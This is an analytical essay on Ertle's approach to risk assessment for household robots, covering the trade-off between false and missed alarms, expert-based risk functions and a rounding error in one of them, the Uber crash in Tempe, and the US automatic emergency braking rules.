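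Ertle takes the term "ambiguous" from Wand and Wang's 1996 work on data quality. They call a representation ambiguous if several states of the world look the same in the system. The simple rule is deliberately ambiguous, since it treats both hot and cold stoves as hot.

### How an extra input causes missed alarms

Engineers call a system that works only if all its parts work a series system, and Ertle applies this idea to complicated safety rules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot recognises a plastic bowl as plastic in 95 per cent of cases and a stove as a stove in 95 per cent. If the errors are independent of each other, the simple rule detects

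0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025

of the hazards. The engineers then add a temperature reading, so that the robot reports a risk only if the plate is hot. If this reading is right 90 per cent of the time when the plate is hot, the rule detects

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.812

of the hazards. The share of missed hazards has nearly doubled, from just under 10 per cent to just under 19, although the new rule describes the accident better than the old one.

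The exact figures assume that the inputs' errors are independent. If bad light or steam spoils several inputs at once, the errors coincide and the rule with three inputs may detect up to 90 per cent of the hazards. If the errors never coincide, it detects only 80 per cent. For the rule with two inputs, the limits are 95 and 90 per cent. Whatever the dependence, adding a requirement with "and" cannot increase the number of hazards detected, because it can only cancel alarms. Many of the cancelled alarms would have been false ones about cold plates, and how much false alarms matter is a separate question.

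This calculation applies only when every input must be right. Engineers can also combine several signs of heat with "or", so that the plate counts as hot if a knob is turned on, an indicator lamp is lit or the infrared sensor reads a high temperature. If each sign independently catches 90 per cent of hot plates, all three miss only one in a thousand, and the rule detects 0.9025 × 0.999 = 0.902 of the hazards. This is practically as good as the simple rule, and the robot can still use a cold hob. However, the signs may not fail independently. A large pan can hide both the lamp and the plate from the robot, and a knob that has been turned off is misleading while the plate is still hot.

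A robot with a single sensor can avoid some of the loss in detection by assuming "hot" whenever it notices that a reading is missing. This fallback doesn't help when the reading is wrong but plausible, for example because the emissivity was set incorrectly or the sensor was pointing at the cold plate next to the hot one. Suppose the 10 per cent failure rate in the example consists of 6 per cent missing readings and 4 per cent wrong ones. With the fallback, the rule detects 0.9025 × 0.96 = 0.866 of the hazards, which recovers a little over half of the loss. A robot whose sensor usually fails by giving no reading would lose very little, so engineers need to know how a sensor fails as well as how often.

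Even a perfect sensor can't predict that somebody will turn on a cold stove later. Ertle therefore thinks it reasonable that a robot shouldn't leave plastic toys on a cold stove or a wood-burning fireplace either. *Warning and Safety instructions*, from a ceramic hob's manual, gives people the same advice, because an object could melt or catch fire if somebody switched on the hob inadvertently. For a robot that puts things down and leaves, this is a stronger argument for "assume hot" than the multiplication of detection rates, because better sensors don't weaken it.

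### Scoring the information channels

Ertle proposes that engineers score the information channels by judgement early in a project, when nobody has measured how reliable they are. They rate each channel for effort, from 0 if it is already available to 3 if it takes an unreasonable amount of work, such as fitting new hardware. They also rate its reliability, from 0 for frequent gross errors to 3 for none. They rate each combination of channels from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how fully it describes the way the hazard comes about.

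When engineers rate a channel's reliability, they count only the errors that the channel adds. The distance between the bowl and the stove comes from the object recogniser, whose errors affect every option equally, so Ertle gives distance a 3. He also gives a 3 to the assumption that the plate is hot, because it involves no sensor that could fail. He gives the stove's knobs and indicator lamp a 1.

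He compares four ways to estimate the likelihood of toxic vapour or fire:

| Combination | Lowest reliability | Coverage | Total effort | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance, "assume hot" | 3 | 3 | 2 | 14 |
| Distance, "assume hot", exposure time | 2 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Distance, temperature sensor, exposure time | 2 | 4 | 5 | 11 |
| Spatial relations such as "on" or "close to", state of the stove, temperature sensor | 1 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

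All these scores fit the formula

score = 3 × lowest reliability + 2 × coverage − total effort + (number of channels − 1).

For the simple rule, this gives 9 + 6 − 2 + 1 = 14. Ertle therefore recommends using distance and assuming a hot plate, but acknowledges that this will cause many false alarms.

The scores are illustrative judgements, and the simple rule leads only because of the deduction for effort. Without that deduction, the simple rule and the combination of distance, temperature sensor and exposure time both score 16. Ertle remarks that effort is not a primary concern for safety. The table also omits an obvious option, using distance and a temperature sensor without exposure time. If its coverage were 4, this option would score 9 + 8 − 4 + 1 = 14, the same as the simple rule.

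Other choices in the scheme favour the precise model. Ertle gives the temperature sensor a reliability of 3, the level for a channel without outliers, but gives a reading of the same temperature only a 2 when he scores the severity of the accident. If engineers rated the sensor 1 because of shiny surfaces and hidden plates, the score for combining it with distance and exposure time would drop from 11 to 8. The formula also uses only the lowest reliability in a combination, so three mediocre channels count as no less reliable than one. Ertle notes that engineers normally multiply the reliabilities in a series system, as in the example with the recognitions. His scores are a useful record of why a team chose certain channels, but they aren't independent evidence that the simple rule is safer.

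He scores the channels for severity in the same way. Counting the people nearby gets only 7, because it takes a lot of effort and is unreliable. Finding out what kind of building the robot is in gets 14, and using the place where its makers intended it to work gets 15. A household robot therefore computes the severity of a fire by assuming that it is in a home and that people could die, without first counting the people nearby.

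### A risk function from expert estimates

Once the engineers have chosen the channels, they need a function that turns them into a risk value. In Ertle's notation, the product of likelihood and severity becomes

risk = f_acc(C_q, Z_q) · f_sev(C_r, Z_r),

where f_acc gives the likelihood and f_sev the severity. C stands for the characteristics that each function uses, such as the distance. Z stands for parameters that the engineers have fixed beforehand or that the robot has learned. Almost any method of calculation can fill the two places, including fault trees and neural networks. Rules of thumb are still in use for related problems: Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, apply them to the safety of people who work beside robots.

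Ertle's worked example is the likelihood of a house fire. He sets the severity to the maximum of 1, so the risk value equals the likelihood. To find the likelihood, he would ask experts to imagine an object made of an unknown plastic at various distances from a cooking plate that is turned on. They assume bad conditions, with other objects nearby, wooden kitchen units and the cooker hood running. The experts then estimate how many of 1,000 such trials would end in a house fire.

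This follows an approach that Ertle takes from the risk analyst Stan Kaplan, who wanted experts to give their evidence along with their numbers. The five sets of estimates in the example come without evidence, because Ertle made them up to show the procedure. For a bowl that touches the plate, the estimates are 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.05. The mean is 0.10, but if the robot used the mean, it would underestimate the risk whenever the experts had happened to be optimistic. Ertle therefore uses an upper confidence limit,

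limit = mean + t · s/√n,

where s is the standard deviation of the estimates, n is the number of experts, and t is a factor from Student's t-distribution, a statistical distribution for small samples. For five experts and a confidence of 99 per cent, t is 3.747. At contact this gives

0.10 + 3.747 × 0.05/√5 = 0.184,

which is higher than any single estimate. The limit falls to 0.043 at 5 centimetres and 0.010 at 10 centimetres.

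This limit accounts for disagreement among the experts, but not for an error they all share. At 15 centimetres, all five estimate the likelihood as zero, so the standard deviation and the limit are also zero. The formula treats their agreement as certainty, which makes it weakest at the distance where the rule stops giving a risk above zero. At 12.5 centimetres, four experts estimate zero and one estimates 0.001, and the limit is 0.00095, slightly below the highest estimate. Engineers could avoid both problems by using the limit or the highest estimate, whichever is greater, and by not letting the value fall to zero just because the experts agree.

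The estimates are also hard to check against fire tests. The 0.80 likelihood in the hob tests is that of an object catching fire, while the experts estimate how often a fire spreads through the house. Their mean estimate of 0.10 at contact would be consistent with the tests if about one in eight burning objects led to a house fire. Testing a hob alone could not confirm that proportion, because it depends on the kitchen and on whether anybody is there to put the fire out.

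### The error in the printed formula

The experts give estimates for only seven distances, from 0 to 15 centimetres. To obtain values in between, Ertle fits a fifth-order polynomial to the upper limits. With *d* as the distance in centimetres, the printed risk function is

risk(d) = −0.000003d⁵ + 0.0001d⁴ − 0.002d³ + 0.0166d² − 0.0748d + 0.1836

for distances from 0 to 15 centimetres, and zero beyond that. If the outlines of the two objects overlap, the risk value stays at 0.184. A bowl in the middle of the plate thus has the same risk value as one that just touches its edge, although Ertle suggests that engineers could include the area of overlap.

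He reports that the polynomial fits well, but the formula as printed does not. The following check is not in his dissertation. At 10 centimetres, the terms add up to

−0.3 + 1 − 2 + 1.66 − 0.748 + 0.1836 = −0.204,

where the experts' upper limit is 0.010. A likelihood cannot be negative, yet the formula gives negative values at every distance from about 6.26 centimetres up to 15:

| Distance (cm) | Experts' upper limit | Printed formula | Polynomial refitted without rounding |
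|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.184 | 0.184 | 0.184 |
| 2.5 | 0.073 | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| 5 | 0.043 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| 7.5 | 0.020 | −0.042 | 0.023 |
| 10 | 0.010 | −0.204 | 0.008 |
| 12.5 | 0.001 | −0.538 | 0.002 |
| 15 | 0 | −1.169 | 0.000 |

The last column shows that rounding causes the error. Refitting the polynomial to Ertle's limits gives a d⁴ coefficient of about 0.000115, which he prints as 0.0001. At 10 centimetres d⁴ is 10,000, so this rounding alone lowers the result by about 0.15. Most of the remaining error comes from rounding the coefficient of d⁵.

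An engineer who copied the printed formula into a robot would create a dangerous rule. A program that looked for the lowest risk value would rate a bowl 15 centimetres from a hot plate as safer than one at the far end of the kitchen. Setting all negative values to zero would fix this error, but the rule would then give a risk of zero from 6.26 centimetres outwards, where the experts' limit is still about 0.03. Even at 5 centimetres, the formula's value is about a third too low.

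More decimal places would correct the formula, but storing the seven limits and drawing straight lines between them is safer. The robot then needs seven numbers instead of six coefficients, the values can never become negative, and an engineer can quickly compare them with the experts' estimates. Ertle wants safety rules that people can read and check, and few people can see from six coefficients that a polynomial goes wrong at 7 centimetres.

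### Steps, straight lines and curves

Simpler functions avoid this kind of error. The simplest, a step function, gives one risk value up to a certain distance and zero beyond it. Ertle suggests it for plastic and heat, with a safety margin included in the distance. Ertle and colleagues had used a step function in 2010 for a robot that handles medicine. Because the risk value is 1 as soon as the robot gives a chemical to a person, the function prevents it from handing over the correct pills as well as the wrong ones.

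For plastic and heat they used the straight line between melting at contact and safety at 50 centimetres. With a risk value of 1 at contact and *d* in centimetres, it is

risk(d) = 1 − d/50,

for distances up to 50 centimetres. Engineers need only two known points to draw such a line. Ertle and colleagues observe that they usually know an extreme value and an uncritical one, even when they know little about what happens in between. The same paper proposes that later experience should update the function.

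Such pieces can also be combined. For a robot that carries a cup of hot coffee towards a person, the risk value in the 2010 simulation rises as the robot gets closer or drives faster. A further function removes this value when the robot hands over the cup, because otherwise the robot could never serve coffee.

The straight line and the experts' curve have very different shapes. At 10 centimetres the line still has 80 per cent of its value at contact, while the experts' limit has fallen to 6 per cent. Their values also mean different things, since the line starts from plastic that is certainly melting and the curve from the likelihood of a house fire. A robot that accepted risk values up to 0.1 would keep the bowl 45 centimetres from the plate if it used the line, but would put it down just under 2 centimetres away if it used the experts' limits joined by straight lines. Engineers therefore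 can't choose an acceptable risk value without knowing which function will produce the numbers.

The shape also determines how much an error in the distance changes the risk. With a step at 50 centimetres, an error of 2 centimetres near the step can change the risk from its full value to zero. With the straight line, the same error changes the risk by 0.04 wherever it occurs. With the experts' limits, which fall steeply near the plate, an error of 2 centimetres there can change the risk by almost 0.09, about half of its maximum.

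A step function also assigns the same risk to every place inside the limit. In a small kitchen where every free surface is within 50 centimetres of the hob, the robot would have no reason to prefer the far end of the worktop to the hotplate. If the risk fell in a straight line with distance, the robot would choose the far end. This seems a good reason to use the line for a first version. The line also needs hardly more knowledge than the step, and anybody can check it in their head.

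### When a simple rule is not cautious

Ertle, Voos and Söffker (2010), in *On Risk Formalization of On-Line Risk Assessment for Safe Decision Making*, describe their safety principles as "generalized and conservative". However, a simple rule is not necessarily conservative. "Assume hot" is a cautious assumption about the plate, but the rule also contains a distance and two labels, which can be chosen carelessly.

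The rule's minimum distance fell from 50 centimetres in the 2010 paper to 15 in the dissertation. Neither number comes from a measurement, and the smaller one covers only fire. Polypropylene melts 220 degrees below its ignition temperature, so a bowl may soften and give off vapour at a distance where it would never burn. If the engineers also used 15 centimetres for toxic vapour, the rule could miss that hazard even with perfect recognition. They would also have to add the robot's measuring error, so a robot that may misjudge distances by 5 centimetres would need a limit of 20 to keep a real gap of 15.

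The simple rule also depends on labels. If nobody has labelled a jug as "plastic", the rule misses the hazard even though it treats every stove as hot. Recognition errors remain too, and in the invented example they cause the rule to miss almost 10 per cent of the hazards. A stove stays where it is, so the robot can reduce these errors by storing the stove's position on a map instead of recognising it each time. If the map is always right, the share of detected hazards rises from 0.9025 to 0.95 without another sensor.

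Distance alone also ignores direction. Ertle's experts estimate the likelihood from the smallest distance between the two objects, so a bowl on the worktop 20 centimetres to the side of a plate has the same risk value as a bowl on a shelf 20 centimetres above it, although hot air rises and the underside of the upper bowl faces the plate. Engineers who want a single distance for all directions have to choose the one that is safe directly above the plate.

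## Weighing false alarms against missed alarms

Ertle defends simple rules partly because he would accept more false alarms to keep missed alarms as rare as possible, which he thinks is the better method in many cases. If a robot wrongly treats a cold hob as hot, it puts the bowl somewhere else in the kitchen, but if it fails to recognize a hot one, the house may burn down. He accepts that engineers may have to refine a rule if it makes so many things look dangerous that the robot can't do its work.

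This leaves open how many false alarms are too many. Taken literally, the goal of making missed alarms "as rare as possible" would justify a robot that never puts anything down. Engineers have to say how bad each error is compared with the other before they can calculate when the simple rule is the right one.

### The probability at which an alarm pays

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the middle of the twentieth century, treats an alarm as a decision under uncertainty. Let *p* be the probability that the hazard is really present. C_false is the extra cost of treating a safe situation as hazardous, and C_missed is the extra cost of treating a hazardous situation as safe. A robot that raises the alarm is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) · C_false. A robot that stays silent has an expected loss of p · C_missed. The alarm is the cheaper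 choice when

p · C_missed > (1 − p) · C_false,

which is the same as

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed).

If a missed alarm is 99 times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 1 per cent, and the robot should treat the stove as hot even when it is 98 per cent sure that the stove is cold. If a missed alarm is only nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The engineers need only this ratio, so they don't have to put a monetary value on either error.

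With a threshold of 1 per cent, an alarm that barely passes it is false 99 times out of 100. A large share of false alarms therefore doesn't prove that a rule is bad, since preventing a very harmful accident can justify them. But the formula also relies on the assumption that the hundredth false alarm does no more harm than the first, which is doubtful when people have to respond to the alarms.

### A thousand bowls beside the stove

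Suppose, with invented numbers, that a robot puts a plastic object down near the stove 1,000 times a year, and that the stove is hot 50 of those times. As in the earlier example, the robot has a 0.9025 probability of recognising both the plastic and the stove. Under the simple rule, it raises an alarm whenever it recognises both. Under the more precise rule, it does so only if a heat sensor also reports heat. The sensor detects 90 per cent of hot plates, so the rule catches 81.2 per cent of the hazards, but it also wrongly reports heat on 5 per cent of cold plates.

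| In 1,000 placements | Simple rule | Rule with heat sensor |
|---|---|---|
| Hot stove, alarm | 45 | 41 |
| Hot stove, no alarm | 5 | 9 |
| Cold stove, alarm | 857 | 43 |
| Cold stove, no alarm | 93 | 907 |

Before rounding, the simple rule catches 4.51 more hazards and raises 814.5 more false alarms. It is the better rule only if a missed alarm costs more than 814.5 / 4.51, or about 180, times as much as a false one. The same figure comes from a short formula:

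break-even ratio = (cold cases / hot cases) × (1 − false readings) / (1 − detection) = 19 × 0.95 / 0.10 = 180.5.

The errors in recognising the bowl and the stove drop out, because they affect both rules equally.

Using the threshold gives the same result. When the sensor reads "cold", the plate is hot in 5 cases out of 907.5, or 0.55 per cent. A robot with the simple rule behaves as if it had the sensor and ignored every reading of "cold". That makes sense only if 0.55 per cent is above the threshold, which requires a missed alarm to be more than 180 times as bad as a false one.

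A household could be better off with no rule about plastic and heat. The simple rule raises 19 false alarms for every hazard it catches, so it does more harm than good if a missed alarm is less than 19 times as bad as a false one. The rule with the sensor is worth having once a missed alarm is slightly worse than a false one.

These figures leave out one of Ertle's reasons for assuming a hot plate, which is that somebody may switch on a cold stove later. Suppose this happens in 1 per cent of the cold cases while the bowl is still there. The simple rule catches most of these nine or ten extra hazards, and the sensor catches hardly any. The break-even ratio then falls from 180 to about 64. This rare event has such a large effect because there are 19 times as many cold stoves as hot ones, so engineers comparing the two rules should try to find out how often it happens.

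### How often the stove is hot

Only 5 per cent of the simple rule's alarms are true, which is exactly the share of occasions on which the stove is hot. It could hardly be otherwise, because the rule uses no information about heat. With the sensor, 49 per cent of the alarms are true. Both figures depend on the base rate, meaning how common the hazard is before the robot checks anything:

| Stove hot in | True alarms, simple rule | True alarms, rule with heat sensor | Simple rule wins if a miss costs more than |
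|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of placements | 1% | 15% | 940 false alarms |
| 5% | 5% | 49% | 180 false alarms |
| 20% | 20% | 82% | 38 false alarms |
| 50% | 50% | 95% | 9.5 false alarms |

In the first row, even a fairly good sensor gives mostly false alarms, because it misreads one cold plate in twenty as hot and there are 99 cold plates for every hot one.

The relevant base rate is how often the stove is hot when the robot puts something down, which may be far higher than the average over a whole day. The robot in Ertle's scenario carries dirty dishes to the sink, so it probably reaches the stove soon after a meal, when the plates may still be hot. A robot that tidies up toys at night would find the same stove cold almost every time. Engineers could reasonably give the first robot the simple rule and the second the sensor.

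The break-even ratio also depends on how often the sensor detects a hot plate. For a stove that is hot in 5 per cent of cases, the ratio would rise from 180 to about 1,800 if the sensor detected 99 per cent of hot plates, and fall to about 45 if it detected only 60 per cent. A team that doesn't know how often its sensor misses a hot plate can't tell which ratio applies.

### Putting a price on the two errors

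The scores that Ertle uses to screen hazards allow a rough test of his preference. He did not intend them as measures of loss, but they do rank the outcomes. Suppose that a false alarm gets his lowest consequence score, 1, because the robot simply puts the bowl elsewhere. For a bowl beside a hot plate, the consequence scores multiplied by the probabilities came to between 21 and 49 for toxic vapour and between 10 and 200 for a fire. Together, these give an average missed alarm a score of between 31 and 249.

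The break-even ratio of 180 lies within this range, so we can't tell from Ertle's own scores whether the simple rule is better. However, a death scores only 1,000 times as high as an event with no consequences, and most people would surely put up with far more than 1,000 detours to prevent a death. If a death scored 100,000, the fire alone would bring the score for a missed alarm to between 1,000 and 20,000, and the simple rule would be much better.

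The preference for false alarms is much weaker for milder accidents. Ertle's worksheet includes a rule that treats every mug as if it might contain hot coffee. A scald that heals scores 20, so even if carelessly handling a full mug always scalded somebody, a missed alarm would be only 20 times as bad as a false one. If the robot could easily tell whether a mug is full, it would probably be better to check.

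A false alarm may also cause more trouble than a detour. In a small kitchen where every free surface is close to the stove, the robot has nowhere else to put the bowl. With 857 false alarms in 1,000 placements, the owner would have to take the bowl out of the robot's gripper more than twice a day. The same rule can therefore work well in a large kitchen and be intolerable in a small one, even though the stove is equally dangerous in both.

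### Stops that are dangerous in themselves

Emergency stops can be dangerous, although engineers often regard stopping as the safe response to a doubtful situation. *Handling change during operation*, by Fogliazza, Calegari and colleagues, reports observations from RECOLL, a demonstration project with a manufacturing robot that shares its workspace with people. When a person did something unexpected, the robot went into an error state and suspended all movement. The most dangerous situations occurred during and after these emergency states. Conservative safety rules had triggered the stops, mostly after people had entered the shared space or interacted with the robot in harmless ways.

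After the milder kind of stop, the robot carries on once the operator confirms that all is well, but after the other kind, somebody has to reset the whole cell and restart the work from the beginning. Fogliazza and colleagues consider the second kind more dangerous because the robot may have stopped with a load in an area where a person could be. They also report that the rules were so restrictive that none of the hazards could injure an operator. The guidance gives no counts, so it doesn't show how often a false alarm led to danger, and a kitchen robot may behave differently after a stop than a factory cell does. Still, a similar problem would arise in a kitchen if a robot froze whenever plastic came close to the stove, because it would leave the bowl hanging beside the hot plate.

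Truck drivers report the same problem at higher speeds. Land Line's *NHTSA*, an article in a magazine for American truckers, describes an investigation that the US road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened in 2023 into automatic braking on some Freightliner trucks. The agency had 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle on the road, and some of the trucks came to a complete stop in the travel lane. Drivers who commented on a planned automatic braking mandate for trucks said that overpass shadows and guardrails on bends had triggered the brakes. Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates* reports that a false activation on a snowy Michigan highway made one driver's truck jackknife and nearly hit the median. These reports show that a needless stop can put people at risk, but the 18 complaints give no rate without the number of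 trucks or miles driven, and the magazine campaigns against the mandate.

This changes the calculation more than any estimate of inconvenience would. Suppose that one false alarm in 100 does as much harm as an average missed alarm. Then a missed alarm is at most 100 times as harmful as a false one, on average. That is below the break-even ratio of 180, so the rule with the sensor is better. Putting a higher value on human life doesn't help the simple rule, because it gives more weight to both errors. So a preference for false alarms is safe only if the robot's response to an alarm is very safe. Putting the bowl on a distant table probably meets that condition, but stopping in a doorway with a pan of hot oil does not.

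### Warnings that people stop heeding

Ertle's design sends the risk value to the robot's planner rather than to a person, who would get tired of the alarms. If the robot called its owner each time instead of moving the bowl itself, the owner would find a cold stove on 19 of 20 visits.

The robot warns the owner about roughly 45 of the 50 hot stoves under the simple rule and roughly 41 with the sensor. This small advantage disappears if the owner heeds the simple rule's warnings less than 90 per cent as often as the sensor rule's. An owner who responded to half of the simple rule's warnings and 90 per cent of the sensor rule's would prevent 23 accidents with the simple rule and 37 with the sensor rule. The simple rule would then lead to more accidents as well as more false alarms, so no weighting of the two could justify it. If the owner switched the warnings off altogether, they would prevent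 no accidents.

An experiment at the University of Hertfordshire gives some idea of how readily people respond to a robot's warnings at home. Menon's *Considering human/machine interactions* describes a preliminary study in which 30 people each sat at a table in a furnished four-bedroom house and solved as many Sudoku puzzles as they could. A robot interrupted each of them four times to say that the oven was on, that the kitchen power sockets were on, that some of the sockets were still on, and that a Pepper robot (a commercial humanoid model) was overheating while it charged in another room. The participants could decide whether to do anything.

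For half of the participants, chosen at random, the robot was polite, kept a suitable distance and approached from the front. For the others it was abrupt, passed too close, came from behind and faced the floor. The share of people who responded differed considerably:

| Warning | Polite robot | Rude robot |
|---|---|---|
| Oven left on | 79% | 50% |
| Sockets still on (second warning) | 71% | 31% |
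| Pepper robot overheating | 79% | 56% |

In the rude robot's group, 15 to 20 per cent of participants went to look and did nothing further. The others who responded inspected the room more thoroughly before removing the hazard than the polite robot's group did, and took longer on average to remove it. The polite robot's group also rated the same hazards as more dangerous.

The study is small. Its percentages fit groups of 14 and 16 people, not two groups of 15, so the difference for the second socket warning is probably 10 out of 14 people compared with 5 out of 16. By an exact test, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large in about one in fifteen such studies.

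Menon varied the Pepper robot's manners but not its accuracy. The oven and the sockets really were on, and participants had no easy way to check the robot's warnings, so the study doesn't measure how fast people lose trust in a robot that is often wrong. But it suggests that people won't act on every true warning, since about a fifth of the participants stayed in their seats even when the robot was polite and the oven was on. Participants responded least when the rude robot repeated a warning about the hazard that people considered the least serious. An owner who hears about the cold stove for the third time in a day is in a similar situation.

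### The crash in Tempe

In March 2018, a test car with an automated driving system killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which developed the system, had built in a delay to protect against false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

The woman was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, while the car approached at about 44 miles per hour. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end, but it kept changing its classification:

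| Seconds before impact | Classified as | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object in turn | Along the next lane and standing still in turn |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
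| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the system discarded the object's previous positions when it predicted a new path. It therefore based its predictions on short segments of her movement instead of her steady progress across the road. It predicted paths partly from the normal goal of each class of object. For a vehicle or bicycle in a lane, that goal was usually to follow the lane. An unknown object had no goal, and the system treated it as stationary.

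Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the investigators as saying, more bluntly, that "The system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". According to the full report, the system could still predict from the observed speed that such a pedestrian would cross the road, provided that it continuously classified the person as a pedestrian, but it never classified this woman as one.

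The system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before the crash. Its designers defined an emergency as a need to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared or to change braking very abruptly. The system then held back the brakes for one second, or until the human operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. The company called this "action suppression", and told the investigators it had added the delay because it was concerned about false alarms making the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. She had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

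Removing the one-second delay alone would have changed little. After the delay, the system braked hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, even if braking hard would have made the impact less severe. The following estimates are not in the NTSB report. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away. If it had braked at once, as hard and as abruptly as its software allowed, it would still have struck her at about 35 miles per hour. Without the delay, the system would therefore have treated the collision as unavoidable and still slowed the car gently, although the operator would have heard the alert a second earlier.

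The system lost more time before that. When it first classified her as a bicycle, 2.6 seconds before the impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could have stopped in about 42 metres within the same braking limits. Predicting then that she was crossing the road would have been enough. The designers had two protections against needless braking, the delay and the limits on how hard and how abruptly the car could brake, and both took effect only after the system had wasted most of its time deciding what she was.

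This is the opposite of over-generalisation. A broad condition such as "something is moving towards the car's lane" applies to a person, a bicycle or a deer, however the system labels it. It would work only if the system kept an object's earlier positions when the label changed. It would probably also raise more false alarms, such as for people who walk up to the kerb and stop. The company later changed the software to keep the earlier positions, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can only soften the impact.

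The delay acted like a high alarm threshold, which makes sense if an attentive operator takes over in every real emergency, because a missed alarm by the software then does little harm. Uber relied on this assumption but had made it less safe by removing the second operator from its test cars and, according to the NTSB, rarely checking how the remaining one behaved. Volvo's built-in collision-avoidance system was also inactive, because it was designed to switch off while Uber's system was being tested. A household robot's makers would repeat the mistake if they set a high threshold because they expected the owner to notice hazards, then sold the robot to people who leave it alone in the kitchen.

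### False activations in the US braking rule

Regulators face the same trade-off when they set braking requirements for ordinary cars. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars to brake automatically before they hit another vehicle or a pedestrian, and it covers false activation separately. *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026) summarises the requirements meant to prevent missed alarms. A car must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour, and it must detect pedestrians in daylight and in darkness. It must also apply the brakes when a collision is imminent, at speeds of up to 90 miles per hour for a vehicle and 45 for a pedestrian. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

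The rule uses two test scenes to check for false alarms. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those that cover trenches at roadworks, and in the other, it drives between two parked cars. The system must not add braking of 0.25 g or more in either scene, where 1 g is the acceleration of a falling object, so a car that brakes for everything would fail. A manufacturer also couldn't easily avoid false alarms with a delay like Uber's, because a car at 62 miles per hour travels 28 metres in one second.

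One half of the rule is much less demanding than the other. Steel plates and parked cars are two known causes of needless braking, but a system can handle both and still brake for the overpass shadows and guardrails that the truckers describe. The scenes also can't show how often a car brakes needlessly. To be 95 per cent confident that false activations occur less than once in 10,000 miles, testers would need about 30,000 miles of driving without one.

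The demands also conflict. A car travelling at 62 miles per hour needs about 56 metres to stop when braking at 0.7 g, so it has to decide at least that far ahead, when its sensors provide less information. If the required speed rises and the sensors stay the same, the system has to brake at a lower probability of a collision, so more of its alarms will be false.

Manufacturers petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule in June 2024, and the agency left it largely unchanged. The industry's trade association took the matter to a federal appeals court in January 2025, and the case has been on hold since that February. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, published on 24 November 2026, announces a proposal to move the deadline for large manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. The proposal is open for public comment for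 60 days, and the 2029 deadline stands unless the agency adopts the change, although the headline and Land Line's report that manufacturers "now have until" 2031 suggest it is already final.

NHTSA's stated reason for the delay is a problem with missed alarms. Cars of the 2025 model year had trouble avoiding contact at high speed and in poor light in preliminary tests. A road safety group quoted in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. NHTSA has also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected stops, which are needed to estimate the harm false alarms cause on the road.

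## From a recognised situation to a decision

A risk value prevents harm only when the robot uses it to choose between actions. Ertle worked out the steps from the camera image to that choice and tested them in three simulations and on a small wheeled robot. In one simulation, set in a two-dimensional kitchen, a user steers the robot with a mouse while it carries a plastic salad bowl towards the stove.

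### From two lists to a risk value

The robot starts with two lists, one of the objects in its gripper and one of the objects around it. Each entry includes a position, a size and the object recogniser's confidence. In this simulation, the recogniser takes the object in the gripper for a plastic bowl with 96 per cent confidence and for a coffee cup with 4 per cent. It takes the object nearby for a stove with 97 per cent and for a washing machine with 2 per cent. The robot then goes through four steps:

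1. It looks up the attributes of the objects. The bowl has the attributes "graspable", "plastic" and "liquid container", and the stove has the attribute "heat".
2. It compares these attributes with the conditions of its 16 safety principles. Three conditions become true: plastic in the gripper near heat, the robot itself near heat, and the robot near any object at all.
3. It finds out which further characteristics these rules need. All three use distance, and the collision rule also uses the robot's speed.
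4. It computes a risk value with each rule and adds the values up.

Suppose the robot is standing still with the bowl 30 distance units from the stove. For plastic near heat, the severity is 0.15, and the probability falls linearly from 1 at 10 units to 0 at 50. The risk value is therefore 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.075. For the robot near heat, it is 0.02 × 0.6 = 0.012, and the collision rule gives zero because the robot isn't moving. The total is 0.087. In the run Ertle describes, the total was about 0.005, which these rules give when the bowl is just under 50 units away.

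This rule set contains the rule about plastic and heat in both orders, so it also covers a robot carrying a hot pan towards a plastic tray. But the risk falls to zero at 50 units if the robot carries the plastic and at 30 if it carries the hot object. Ertle doesn't explain why these values differ, although the danger is the same in both cases.

The steps work only if the stove is on the list. A robot with limited computing power selects what it perceives according to its task, and a stove is irrelevant to carrying a bowl to the sink. Ertle therefore requires the perception system to treat anything that could contribute to a risk as relevant. In their work on planning, Ertle and colleagues assume that the robot's picture of its surroundings is complete and that all underlying processes work without faults. They admit that neither assumption is trivial.

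### Redundant copies of the risk server

Ertle puts the risk assessment in a separate server program, and the planner sends it each situation to be checked. Several copies of the server can run on different devices, and engineers can build them with different compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code. A voter program compares the copies' answers and detects when one differs from the others.

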